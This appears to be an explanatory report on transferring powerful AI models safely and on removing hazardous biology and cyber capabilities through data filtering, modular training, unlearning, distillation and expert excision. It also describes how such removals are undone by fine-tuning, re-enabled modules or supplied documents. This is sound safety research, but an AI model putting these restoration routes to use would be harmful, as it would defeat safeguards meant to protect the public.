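Handing over the full model makes most sense when the buyer takes on the whole company, including its security staff, or when the baseline shows that the model can do little that a free model can't. The conditions of the transfer might require the buyer to keep the filters running, forbid resale and allow audits. A court can punish a breach, but it can't retrieve weights that somebody has already copied.

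Handing over a reduced model gives the successor most of the value and leaves the holder less dependent on the successor's promises. This works only if the removal holds and the holder keeps back everything on the inventory that would undo it, including old checkpoints that would give the buyer the full model. The holder may also decide that some subjects aren't worth removing. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

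Under the third arrangement, the successor uses the model on servers that the holder controls. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes such an arrangement. The department gets OpenAI's models for classified work, but only through the cloud and with safeguards that OpenAI runs. OpenAI doesn't supply versions without safety training or install models on devices in the field. Engineers with security clearances assist the department, and OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it. This is the company's own account, written during a public dispute about military AI, and outsiders can't check how well the controls work. Still, if the administration changes, the next one will inherit the contract but not the model files.

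Where possible, hosting the model for the successor without handing over the weights is probably the safest way to provide a working model, because the holder can correct its own mistakes later. But the holder has to survive the transfer and keep its servers out of the successor's reach. A bankrupt company or an outgoing government can't guarantee its own survival, and a company facing requisition can't guarantee control of its servers.

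The holder can also hand over nothing. In a private sale, this costs the holder money and harms nobody else. In an insolvency, creditors will object to losing an asset, and a government may order the company to hand over the weights. The holder can store a withheld model instead of destroying it, and some developers have promised to preserve models they retire, but the stored weights will still be a problem at the next transfer.

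A holder can combine these choices. Li and colleagues suggest serving an unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved users such as security professionals and virologists. In a handover, the successor could get the unlearned model's weights, and a trusted third party could run the full model for vetted defenders.

### OpenAI, Cursor and SpaceX

In 2026 OpenAI tried to withdraw access to its models after a customer was sold. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool, on 14 August. Cursor had offered OpenAI's models to its users for nearly four years, under a contract that gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would cancel. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shutoff on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and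 ruled out supplying any new models before then.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and cited his admission about xAI. It also wrote that its upcoming model, Astra, gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its technology. The decision was therefore mostly about whether OpenAI could trust the owner, and less about hazardous capabilities.

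The cutoff never took place. OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The renamed tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had meant to keep from the tool's new owner. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that almost nothing is known about these protections and that OpenAI hasn't explained its change of mind. Clubic also relays unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before a stock market listing.

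OpenAI could threaten to withdraw because it had a change-of-control clause and had never given Cursor the weights. But developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, according to Constantin, and a cutoff wouldn't have erased outputs that Cursor had already stored. A holder that relies on withholding access also has to keep refusing, possibly for years, while the successor offers it money.

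### Is removal justified?

The main argument for removal is that the holder can't know what will happen to the model. It can investigate a buyer but not whoever buys the model next, and a government that receives the model may lose the next election. Security is a separate concern, since even a well-intentioned successor may have weaker security than the current holder. Bowen and colleagues note that a single breach or disloyal employee could expose the unprotected weights and bypass every safeguard at once.

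The holder should run its baseline tests on the best freely available models as well as its own, and concentrate on what its own model can do that they can't. Anyone can download a model that scores 86% on the biology section of WMDP, which is a good reason not to spend months removing textbook virology. Removal may still be worthwhile, because WMDP tests knowledge, and the most capable models may be far better than free ones at using it, for instance by diagnosing why an experiment failed.

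Removal also takes knowledge away from defenders. After Li and colleagues made the model Yi-34B unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, its score on general computer security questions fell from 84% to 46%. Its virology score fell from 57% to 28%, close to guessing, although its college biology score fell only about six points. These were broad academic questions that a nurse or a network administrator might need to answer. The results come from one early method, and later methods may spare more of the harmless knowledge.

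Li and colleagues reply that some biological knowledge is mainly useful for attack. They think a model could lose the history of bioweapons programmes, for example, with little harm to work on countermeasures. They concede that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders, and in that field they recommend giving approved defenders access to the full model. A company that keeps its weights can do this, but in a handover somebody else would have to keep the full model and vet its users. The case for removal is therefore much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A government could reasonably complain if it received a model without cyber skills while its rivals' models still had them.

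The new government might also complain that its predecessor had no right to disarm it. Voters paid for the model, and they may just have rejected the people who want to decide what it can do. A private seller can answer this easily, because it may sell less than it owns as long as it tells the buyer. An outgoing government doesn't own the model in that sense, so its best reply is that a biological attack would harm people in other countries, who have no vote in the election. Most states have also promised by treaty not to make biological weapons, so a lawful successor loses no weapon it was entitled to build. Both replies are much weaker for cyber capabilities, which many governments use openly for espionage and defence.

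OpenAI's military contract raises a milder version of the same dispute. It refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood when the two sides signed, and OpenAI says its systems must follow those standards even if the laws change. If a future Congress relaxed the rules, a private company could still be applying the old ones. The dispute is milder because the department agreed to these terms and can look for another supplier, whereas a government that inherits a stripped model didn't agree to the removals.

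An outgoing government might also remove valuable civilian abilities to spite its opponents and call this safety. It could reduce suspicion of this by setting the rules for removal before it knows who will succeed it, and by removing only what it would deny to any successor. It should also let outsiders check the removal, and it should tell the new government exactly what is missing, whereas de Klerk didn't tell the ANC about South Africa's nuclear bombs until they were gone. If the new government wanted a removed capability, it could then pay to train it back in, and would have to justify that decision to its voters.

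## Training a model so that the capability is absent or can be cut out

A government that sets its rules for removal early, or a company that plans to sell a model or release its weights, can act before training starts. The model's holder can then keep hazardous text out of the training data, or arrange the training so that whatever the model learns from such text collects in weights that can be deleted later. In experiments on biology and medicine, both approaches withstood fine-tuning much better than changes to a finished model did. Neither helps an administrator who takes over a bankrupt company's model, unless the company planned ahead, because starting again means paying for a new pretraining run.

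### Filtering out documents

The simplest method is to delete documents about the hazardous subject from the training data. One of the most thorough public tests is *Deep Ignorance*, in which researchers from EleutherAI (a nonprofit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to train a model on data that excluded the biology behind biological weapons.

A pretraining collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, so running a capable model on all of them would take too much computation. The researchers instead filtered the documents in two stages. They had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then searched every document for those terms. This search cleared more than 91% of the documents without further review. Documents with at least two of the terms could go on to a classifier, which was trained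 on expert-labelled examples to distinguish hazardous biology from harmless text with the same vocabulary. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main stage of pretraining, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the text search had flagged, about 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier in only one version of the model, during a final stage of training on higher-quality text, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%.

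They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (another name for weights) on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On subjects outside biology, they did as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which in earlier studies had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not change the filtered models' scores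 on hazardous biology. This is useful in a handover because a successor will probably fine-tune the model for ordinary business reasons.

Still, 10,000 steps isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They think finding good training material would be harder. If so, the documents that the filter rejected would give a successor the material to restore the capability, and they belong on the holder's inventory with the forget set. The researchers withheld theirs as a precaution, but much of the material would be public anyway, so withholding it only makes the capability harder for a successor to restore.

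Filtering fails when somebody puts the missing facts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested filtered models with and without the abstract. The models did well when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

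It is hard to say how much this matters. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. The questions were also designed to be easy enough for a non-expert to answer from the abstract. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can still understand text it is given, but not that it could combine twenty papers into a working procedure, which is closer to what a holder should fear. A 6.9-billion-parameter model probably couldn't do that, but a much more capable one might.

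The researchers also tried training the models on biology documents that another AI model had rewritten to be false. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the false documents still taught them enough vocabulary to guess well.

### Filtering out individual words

Deleting whole documents can discard a lot of useful text, because a long article on farming may contain only two sentences about a pathogen. It can also miss short passages in the documents that are kept. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages, even though its developers had tried to train it on English alone. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for filtering tokens instead of documents.

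They tried two versions. In one, the model reads the unwanted tokens as context but never learns to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces each unwanted token, so the model doesn't see the original. Either way, the rest of the document stays in the training data.

Deciding which tokens to remove is difficult because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security, depending on the sentence. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into recognisable features, some of which respond to medical text. They used those features to label a sample of tokens, then trained a small classifier that takes little compute on the labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token to classify it.

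The researchers' own models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to keep biology. After token filtering, the largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its open-ended answers were often nonsense ("Bone cysts are a type of bacteria"). Its biology scores fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected.

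Token filtering produced a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an ordinary model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Neither figure measures how much work it takes to restore the capability, because fine-tuning a finished model on medicine is much quicker than repeating its pretraining. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, restoring the capability took about 13 times as many tokens after the better version of token filtering as it did after RMU, a method for making a finished model unlearn a subject. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as after RMU.

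Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made a model better at declining medical questions, even though a model has to recognise such questions to decline them. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without declining more ordinary ones. With document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. A hostile successor can train refusals away, but most users of a reduced model won't be hostile, and a refusal is safer for them than invented medical advice.

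Labelling errors are a more serious problem. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added even a few more errors. A holder can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then loses more useful knowledge. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very large model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter missed.

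### Confining the capability to weights that can be deleted

A filtered run also produces only one model, with a fixed set of gaps, so a holder that wants to use the full model until the transfer would have to train a second model. Localisation avoids this by steering the hazardous knowledge into a known part of the network, which can be cut out at the transfer.

It relies on a detail of how training works. After each prediction, the training algorithm calculates a small correction for every weight, called a gradient, and normally applies all of them. Localisation applies only some of the corrections, and the choice depends on what the text is about. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called SGTM (selective gradient masking), which works as follows when the unwanted subject is biology:

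1. Before training, the engineers reserve a small part of every layer of the network for biology. In the main experiment they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which do much of the remaining processing.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, it uses the whole network to make its prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
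3. When it trains on text that is confidently labelled as something else, the engineers switch the reserved weights off. The rest of the network learns to manage without them.
4. When the text has no reliable label, all the weights take part and all of them change.
5. After training, the engineers set the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled biology text mostly changes the reserved weights, even though nothing forces it to, because those weights soon specialise in biology. Researchers call this absorption. It matters in the fourth step because most of the text in the experiment had no label, and the general weights could otherwise have learned from any biology that the classifier missed. Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled.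 After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

For the biology experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, deleted the reserved weights, and then fine-tuned the model to restore its knowledge of biology. The model needed 350 steps to reach the level of an ordinary model, seven times the 50 needed after unlearning with RMU. This is a real advantage over unlearning, but not over filtering. A model trained with a strict filter, which removed chemistry, medicine and environmental science along with biology, also needed 350 steps, and one trained with a filter for biology alone needed 325.

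SGTM does less damage than filtering for the same amount of forgetting. The SGTM model kept more knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model, and lost more biology than the model with the weaker filter. But SGTM made general learning about 5% or 6% less efficient. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so all the evidence comes from how well they predicted text.

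### Modules that can be switched off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Instead of reserving weights inside the existing network, it adds a small extra module to each layer for every hazardous subject. The output of a layer is then a simple sum:

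output = core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cybersecurity(x) + m₃ · nuclear physics(x) + m₄ · Lisp(x)

Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Lisp, a little-used programming language, stood in for specialised code. With four switches, one training run gives 16 possible models.

When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module make predictions together, and the other modules stay off. Training always updates the virology module. In the main experiments, it also updated the core on about half of the batches of hazardous text, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the core weights as frozen at this point. Engineers can adjust how often the core is updated on hazardous text. More frequent updates improve the model's virology when the module is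 on but leave more virology knowledge behind when it is off. On ordinary text, training always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

Roland and colleagues tested the four subjects on models with 800 million parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and general performance barely fell. They compared five of the 16 possible models with five models trained separately on filtered text, which took five times as much computation to train. GRAM did much better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. With the modules off, it predicted text on the deleted subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. The 60% partly reflects general knowledge of English, which accounts for much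 of a model's ability to predict the text of, for example, a virology paper.

They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between a model trained on a subject and one that wasn't grew with size, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering throughout. This is encouraging, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion didn't fit the pattern of the others. Their fine-tuning attack was also mild, using about half a million tokens. Nobody knows yet whether the separation survives post-training, which every commercial model goes through.

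GRAM would suit a holder that expects a transfer but doesn't know who the successor will be. The holder could use the full model for years and decide just before the transfer which modules to leave out. A vetted defence laboratory might get the virology module, while a commercial buyer might get none of the modules.

However, a deleted module can be put back. Roland and colleagues showed that turning a module up from zero to one restores its capability to the normal level. Unlike an old fine-tuning adapter, the module fits the reduced model perfectly, because the developer trained the two together. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had only 49 million parameters, so the file would be small and easy to hide. Whoever holds the module therefore has to guard or destroy it as carefully as the full model.

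Filtering leaves no parent model to steal and no dangerous checkpoint to track down, because no version of the model ever had the capability. A holder that has no use for a capability should probably filter it out, and use localisation only for capabilities it needs to keep until the transfer.

### Training against the capability

A model trained on filtered text may still learn the missing subject quickly if it is later trained on it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to slow that learning. They also used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step on some of the removed documents, adjusting its weights to make the correct next word less likely.

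At 1.03 billion parameters, the model trained with DETER needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. Token filtering took 0.23 million and RMU 0.15 million. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at 1.03 billion.

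Removal is judged by comparison with a model that was never taught the capability. A model trained on filtered text is already roughly that, so DETER aims to go beyond removal, making medicine harder to learn than it would be for a model that had never studied it.

The side effects were modest. General text prediction barely changed in the largest model. Biology performance fell somewhat more than under filtering alone, but less than under token filtering or RMU.

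However, all of these defences were weak in absolute terms. Every model caught up within the attack's 2.09 million tokens, which is only 0.01% of the DETER model's pretraining data and roughly the length of a few hundred research papers. On medical questions, as opposed to medical text, DETER stayed ahead of plain filtering throughout a longer attack, but token filtering had drawn level with DETER by the end. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining DETER with token filtering, which they haven't yet tried.

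DETER's 0.10 million tokens for filtering and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* can both be correct, because the papers measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested larger models on exam questions about hazardous biology, while DETER measured recovery by how well models predicted medical papers. DETER's models were fine-tuned on papers from the same collection, so part of their quick recovery may have come from learning how such papers are written. A holder can use either study to compare methods, but shouldn't compare token counts between the two.

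Glarou and Jaggi also found that the first test scores after a removal can be misleading. Training software keeps a running record of recent corrections to guide the next ones. When ordinary training and the reverse steps shared one record, the finished model scored far lower on medicine than when each had its own. Nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and sharing the record did much more damage to the model's performance in biology. Separate records made the removal more resistant to fine-tuning in most of the comparisons.

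### What developers do in practice

None of these experiments involved a leading commercial model. *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that several big developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but that none had given details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Anthropic has experimented with filtering out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, expect that developers may prefer to avoid the extra complexity.

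The best-known attempts to limit a capability while training a commercial model concern hacking. Anthropic says it tried to selectively reduce cyber ability in Claude Opus 4.7. The system card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, describes Opus 4.7 as much less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable system overall, so this difference is not good evidence that the effort worked. Measuring its effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without it.

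Anthropic deliberately left out training focused on cyber tasks for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as it had for Opus 4.8. The model got better at them anyway, which Anthropic attributes to broader gains in capability, according to Quartz (2026). In Anthropic's own tests on open-source software, Opus 5 found 79.4% of the flaws, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80%. However, it turned its findings into working exploits in only four challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic attributes this gap to its decision not to train the model directly on offensive tasks.

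Less reassuringly, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Opus 5 completed a whole attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. The network was one of three simulated networks in the test, and the model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. This account comes from onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*, which cites the institute's findings as reproduced in section 3.3.6 of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

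The two results may be consistent. Breaking into a company's network often depends more on finding reused passwords, badly configured servers and known flaws that nobody has fixed than on inventing new exploits. A persistent model that is good at programming and system administration could do most of this without special training. Writing an exploit for a newly discovered flaw is a narrower skill, and leaving out the practice may have weakened it more. But Mythos 5 and Opus 5 also differ in other ways, so the gap in exploits can't be attributed entirely to the missing training.

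Leaving out specialised practice is also a weaker measure than filtering. Opus 5 was presumably still trained on a great deal of ordinary writing about computer security during pretraining. Its results show that a developer can't prevent hacking ability just by declining to teach it directly, but they don't prove that a filter would fail in this field.

### Can hazardous skills be separated from general ones?

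A filter probably would not do much better, because filters remove documents by topic. This suits knowledge such as the mutations that help a particular virus spread, which *Deep Ignorance* describes as precise and found in only a small share of documents. A model that never reads those documents is unlikely to work out the facts for itself.

Hacking relies on some facts of this kind, such as the details of known flaws, but a lot of it is ordinary programming put to a different use. A model finds a security flaw the same way it finds any other bug, by reading code carefully and noticing where the code does something its author didn't intend. No topic filter would reject a lesson on how programs manage memory, or a million examples of programmers fixing crashes. Rathi and Radford acknowledge the general problem that their classifier removes text about a subject, while the text that builds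 the ability may look unrelated and pass through.

GRAM included a cybersecurity module, and deleting it worked about as well as filtering. But the module learned from academic papers on security, and the test measured how well the model predicted more such papers. The model was not tested on hacking, and at 800 million parameters it would presumably have failed even with the module on. The experiment shows that engineers can separate the contents of security papers from the rest of a model's knowledge. It is still unknown whether they can separate the skill of hacking from the skill of coding, and both Roland and colleagues and Anthropic say that some capabilities may be too entangled for any method to separate cleanly.

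Entanglement is also a problem for the definition of removal, which relies on a reference model that never studied the hazardous material. If hacking ability comes from general coding skill, the reference model will have much of it too. A holder could then truthfully say that it had removed everything it taught the model about hacking, and still hand over a model that can attack a company's network. For cyber capabilities, a holder should therefore assess what the model can still do, as well as how hard it would be to restore what it lost.

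Biology may move in the same direction. At present a model needs particular facts to help with a pathogen, and a filter can catch the documents that contain them. A model much better at scientific reasoning might work out some of the missing facts from general biochemistry. The largest filtered model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and was weak even for its size, so the results can't rule this out.

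A holder that foresees a transfer can still gain something by withholding cyber training. If the gap in working exploits is even partly due to Anthropic's decision, a reduced model would give an unskilled attacker less help. But the successor could supply the missing training later, starting with a model that is already good at finding flaws. To reduce the capability much further, the holder would probably have to weaken the model's programming in general, which is a large part of what a buyer would be paying for.

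## Removing a capability from a finished model

An administrator who takes over a bankrupt developer can try unlearning on its existing models, though it is too late to filter their training data. The standard methods take little compute and produce impressive test scores, but ordinary fine-tuning can restore most of what even the best of them suppressed. Two newer methods resist fine-tuning better. One rebuilds the model's weights, and the other deletes some of them.

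### RMU

The best-known unlearning method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Li and colleagues published it with the WMDP test, and they call it CUT in one version of the paper.

As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and normal ones for everything else. The engineers need a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set, which is ordinary text whose knowledge should stay. They then work as follows:

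1. They save a frozen copy of the original model, choose one early layer to monitor, and pick a random direction, meaning a random list of numbers as long as the layer's activations.
2. They feed the model text from the forget set and adjust the weights so that the activations in the monitored layer move towards the random direction.
3. They feed it text from the retain set and adjust the weights so that the activations stay close to those in the frozen copy.
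4. They repeat both adjustments many times, changing only the weights in a few layers up to the monitored one.

Training minimises the sum of two squared distances, one for each set:

loss = average over forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain set of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the model's activations for token t, and h₀(t) is the frozen copy's. The random direction is u, and c sets how far to push along it. The weight given to preserving ordinary knowledge is α. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied RMU to the open model Qwen3.5 by changing three of its 40 layers. The later layers then received something close to noise whenever the model read about dangerous biology, so its answers on the subject became much worse.

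Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that RMU lowered WMDP scores while mostly preserving scores on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. They could not recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts or with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from the activations. But the models of the time had less of this knowledge to remove. According to *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), one of them, Zephyr-7B, answered only 43.1% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly before any unlearning. Guessing would give about 25%.

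Li and colleagues also intended unlearning for a company that keeps its weights and serves the model to customers. If someone tricks the model into answering after unlearning, it has less hazardous knowledge to reveal. The company can also repeat the unlearning whenever a customer's fine-tuning restores the knowledge. After a handover, the successor would decide whether to repeat it.

RMU mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, because it changes the weights in only a few early layers to disrupt how the model processes hazardous text. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning* shows that a low score is weak evidence of removal. Its method redirects activations while the model is running and never changes the weights, yet it cut Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score to 26.5%, close to guessing, while lowering its MMLU score by less than one point. A successor could undo this by running the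 same file without the redirection.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes a sensible way to look for knowledge that remains after unlearning. Most of its recovery methods don't change the weights, so anything they recover must have been there already. Its fine-tuning experiments mainly used small or unrelated datasets that could not have taught the model the hazardous material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites this work among the evidence that a few steps of fine-tuning can restore supposedly unlearned capabilities.

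RMU is also fairly imprecise, because hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in the activations and RMU pushes all of these activations in the same random direction. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a variant that targets selected features instead. This might spare more useful knowledge, but that alone is no reason to expect the hazardous knowledge to stay removed for longer.

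### Gradient ascent and preference-based unlearning

Other methods train on the model's predictions instead of its activations. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the next word of a hazardous text less likely. The method has no built-in limit on how far it lowers that likelihood. When Jin and colleagues used it to remove biology from Qwen3.5, the WMDP score fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. But the MMLU score also fell, from 82.4% to 28.1%, and the model could no longer solve any of the word problems on a math test.

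The obvious fix is to add ordinary training on the retain set, a method called gradient difference. In the same tests, this protected Qwen3.5 but left its hazardous biology score almost unchanged, at 81.0%. The score of another open model, Gemma 4, fell from 78.9% to 28.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning then brought it back to 77.4%.

Preference-based unlearning adapts the post-training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. The main example, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats hazardous text as an answer that people have rejected. It lowers the text's probability, with a weaker push the further that probability falls below the original model's. This avoids the runaway damage of gradient ascent, but Qwen3.5 still scored 76.4% on biology after NPO in Jin and colleagues' test.

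Jin and colleagues found that the same unlearning method could do well on one model and badly on another, even after they had tuned each one. A holder therefore can't assume that a method chosen from a published ranking will work on its own model.

### Why the right answers are not enough

These methods may fail because they don't teach the model exactly the right outputs. Lee and colleagues tested whether doing so would remove the knowledge, using a small model of 100 million parameters that they had trained on English and Korean. They trained a reference model on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were practically indistinguishable.

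The bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have lost its Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one learned it much faster. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the model was supposed to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the reference model's predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did. The bilingual model had been given the same training, so it must have relearned Korean faster because of its starting weights. Fine-tuning had made the bilingual model behave as if it knew no Korean, but much of its knowledge of Korean remained.

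### Distilling the model after unlearning

This result suggests that the holder could distil the unlearned model, called the teacher, into a new one, called the student, and hand over only the student. The teacher's weights still contain traces of the hazardous knowledge, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU. Every student was harder to retrain than its teacher, and some were nearly as hard to retrain as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The student also inherits the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher got only 62% of the wanted problems right and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted ones, and its student did worse than the other students.

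Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn-noise-distill-on-outputs). It damages the old weights without erasing them completely:

1. The engineers apply an ordinary unlearning method, which gives them a suppressed model.
2. They copy the suppressed model, shrink all the weights in the copy and usually add some random noise.
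3. They train the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. In the experiments, they stopped when it had recovered at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the retain set, or when they had used all the pretraining data once.

The second step follows a simple formula:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

If α is 0, the copy is undamaged. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from random weights. In between, a higher α makes the hazardous capability harder to restore but lengthens the repair. Korean became noticeably harder to relearn even at an α of 0.2, but arithmetic did so only at 0.55 or higher. The noise level β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

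At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to retraining as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation as training from scratch and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and tried to restore its WMDP scores in seven ways. UNDO made the knowledge harder to restore than unlearning alone did, but it also lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. That's plausible, but so far UNDO has a clear lead only in the small language and arithmetic experiments.

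Cost is the main obstacle in a handover. For a leading model, 60–80% of the original training computation is very expensive, and an insolvent company could hardly afford it. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one can remove the capability for little extra money by unlearning it first. A commercial buyer may well be content with the smaller model. The holder still has to guard or destroy both the original model and the unlearned teacher.

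### Moving the knowledge into experts that can be cut out

Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to give a finished model something like GRAM's removable modules, which a developer has to include from the start of training. Their method, REX (relocating into removable experts), works on mixture-of-experts models. The layers of such a model contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. The version of Qwen3.5 they tested has 256 experts in every layer, and the router picks eight at a time.

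REX has four stages:

1. **Add experts.** The engineers run hazardous and ordinary text through the model and count how often the router picks each expert. In every layer, they find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with ordinary text, and add a copy of each. They then scale down the originals, by half for biology in Qwen3.5, to weaken the hazardous knowledge in them without crippling the model.
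2. **Move the knowledge.** They train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, while ordinary text changes only the old ones and can't use the new ones at all. The router learns from both, with penalties that steer hazardous text towards the new experts and ordinary text away from them.
3. **Excise the new experts.** They delete the new experts from every layer, together with the router's entries for them.
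4. **Clean up.** They apply a light version of RMU to the experts that remain in a few early layers.

The second stage relies on the fact that neural networks tend to lose knowledge they are no longer trained on. The old experts get no more training on hazardous text, so their knowledge of it gradually fades. For Qwen3.5, the engineers didn't train the new experts at all during this stage, which were copies that already had the knowledge. The work consisted of redirecting hazardous text to these copies while the old experts lost their knowledge of it.

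Removing biology capabilities from Qwen3.5 took 273 million tokens of training. That is very little compared with pretraining, and probably affordable even for a holder in financial trouble.

As a check, Jin and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen old experts from another model, Intern-S2. Its biology score fell only from 79.4% to an average of 78.9%. Removing the new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%, so the procedure had put some of the biology knowledge in the new experts, as intended.

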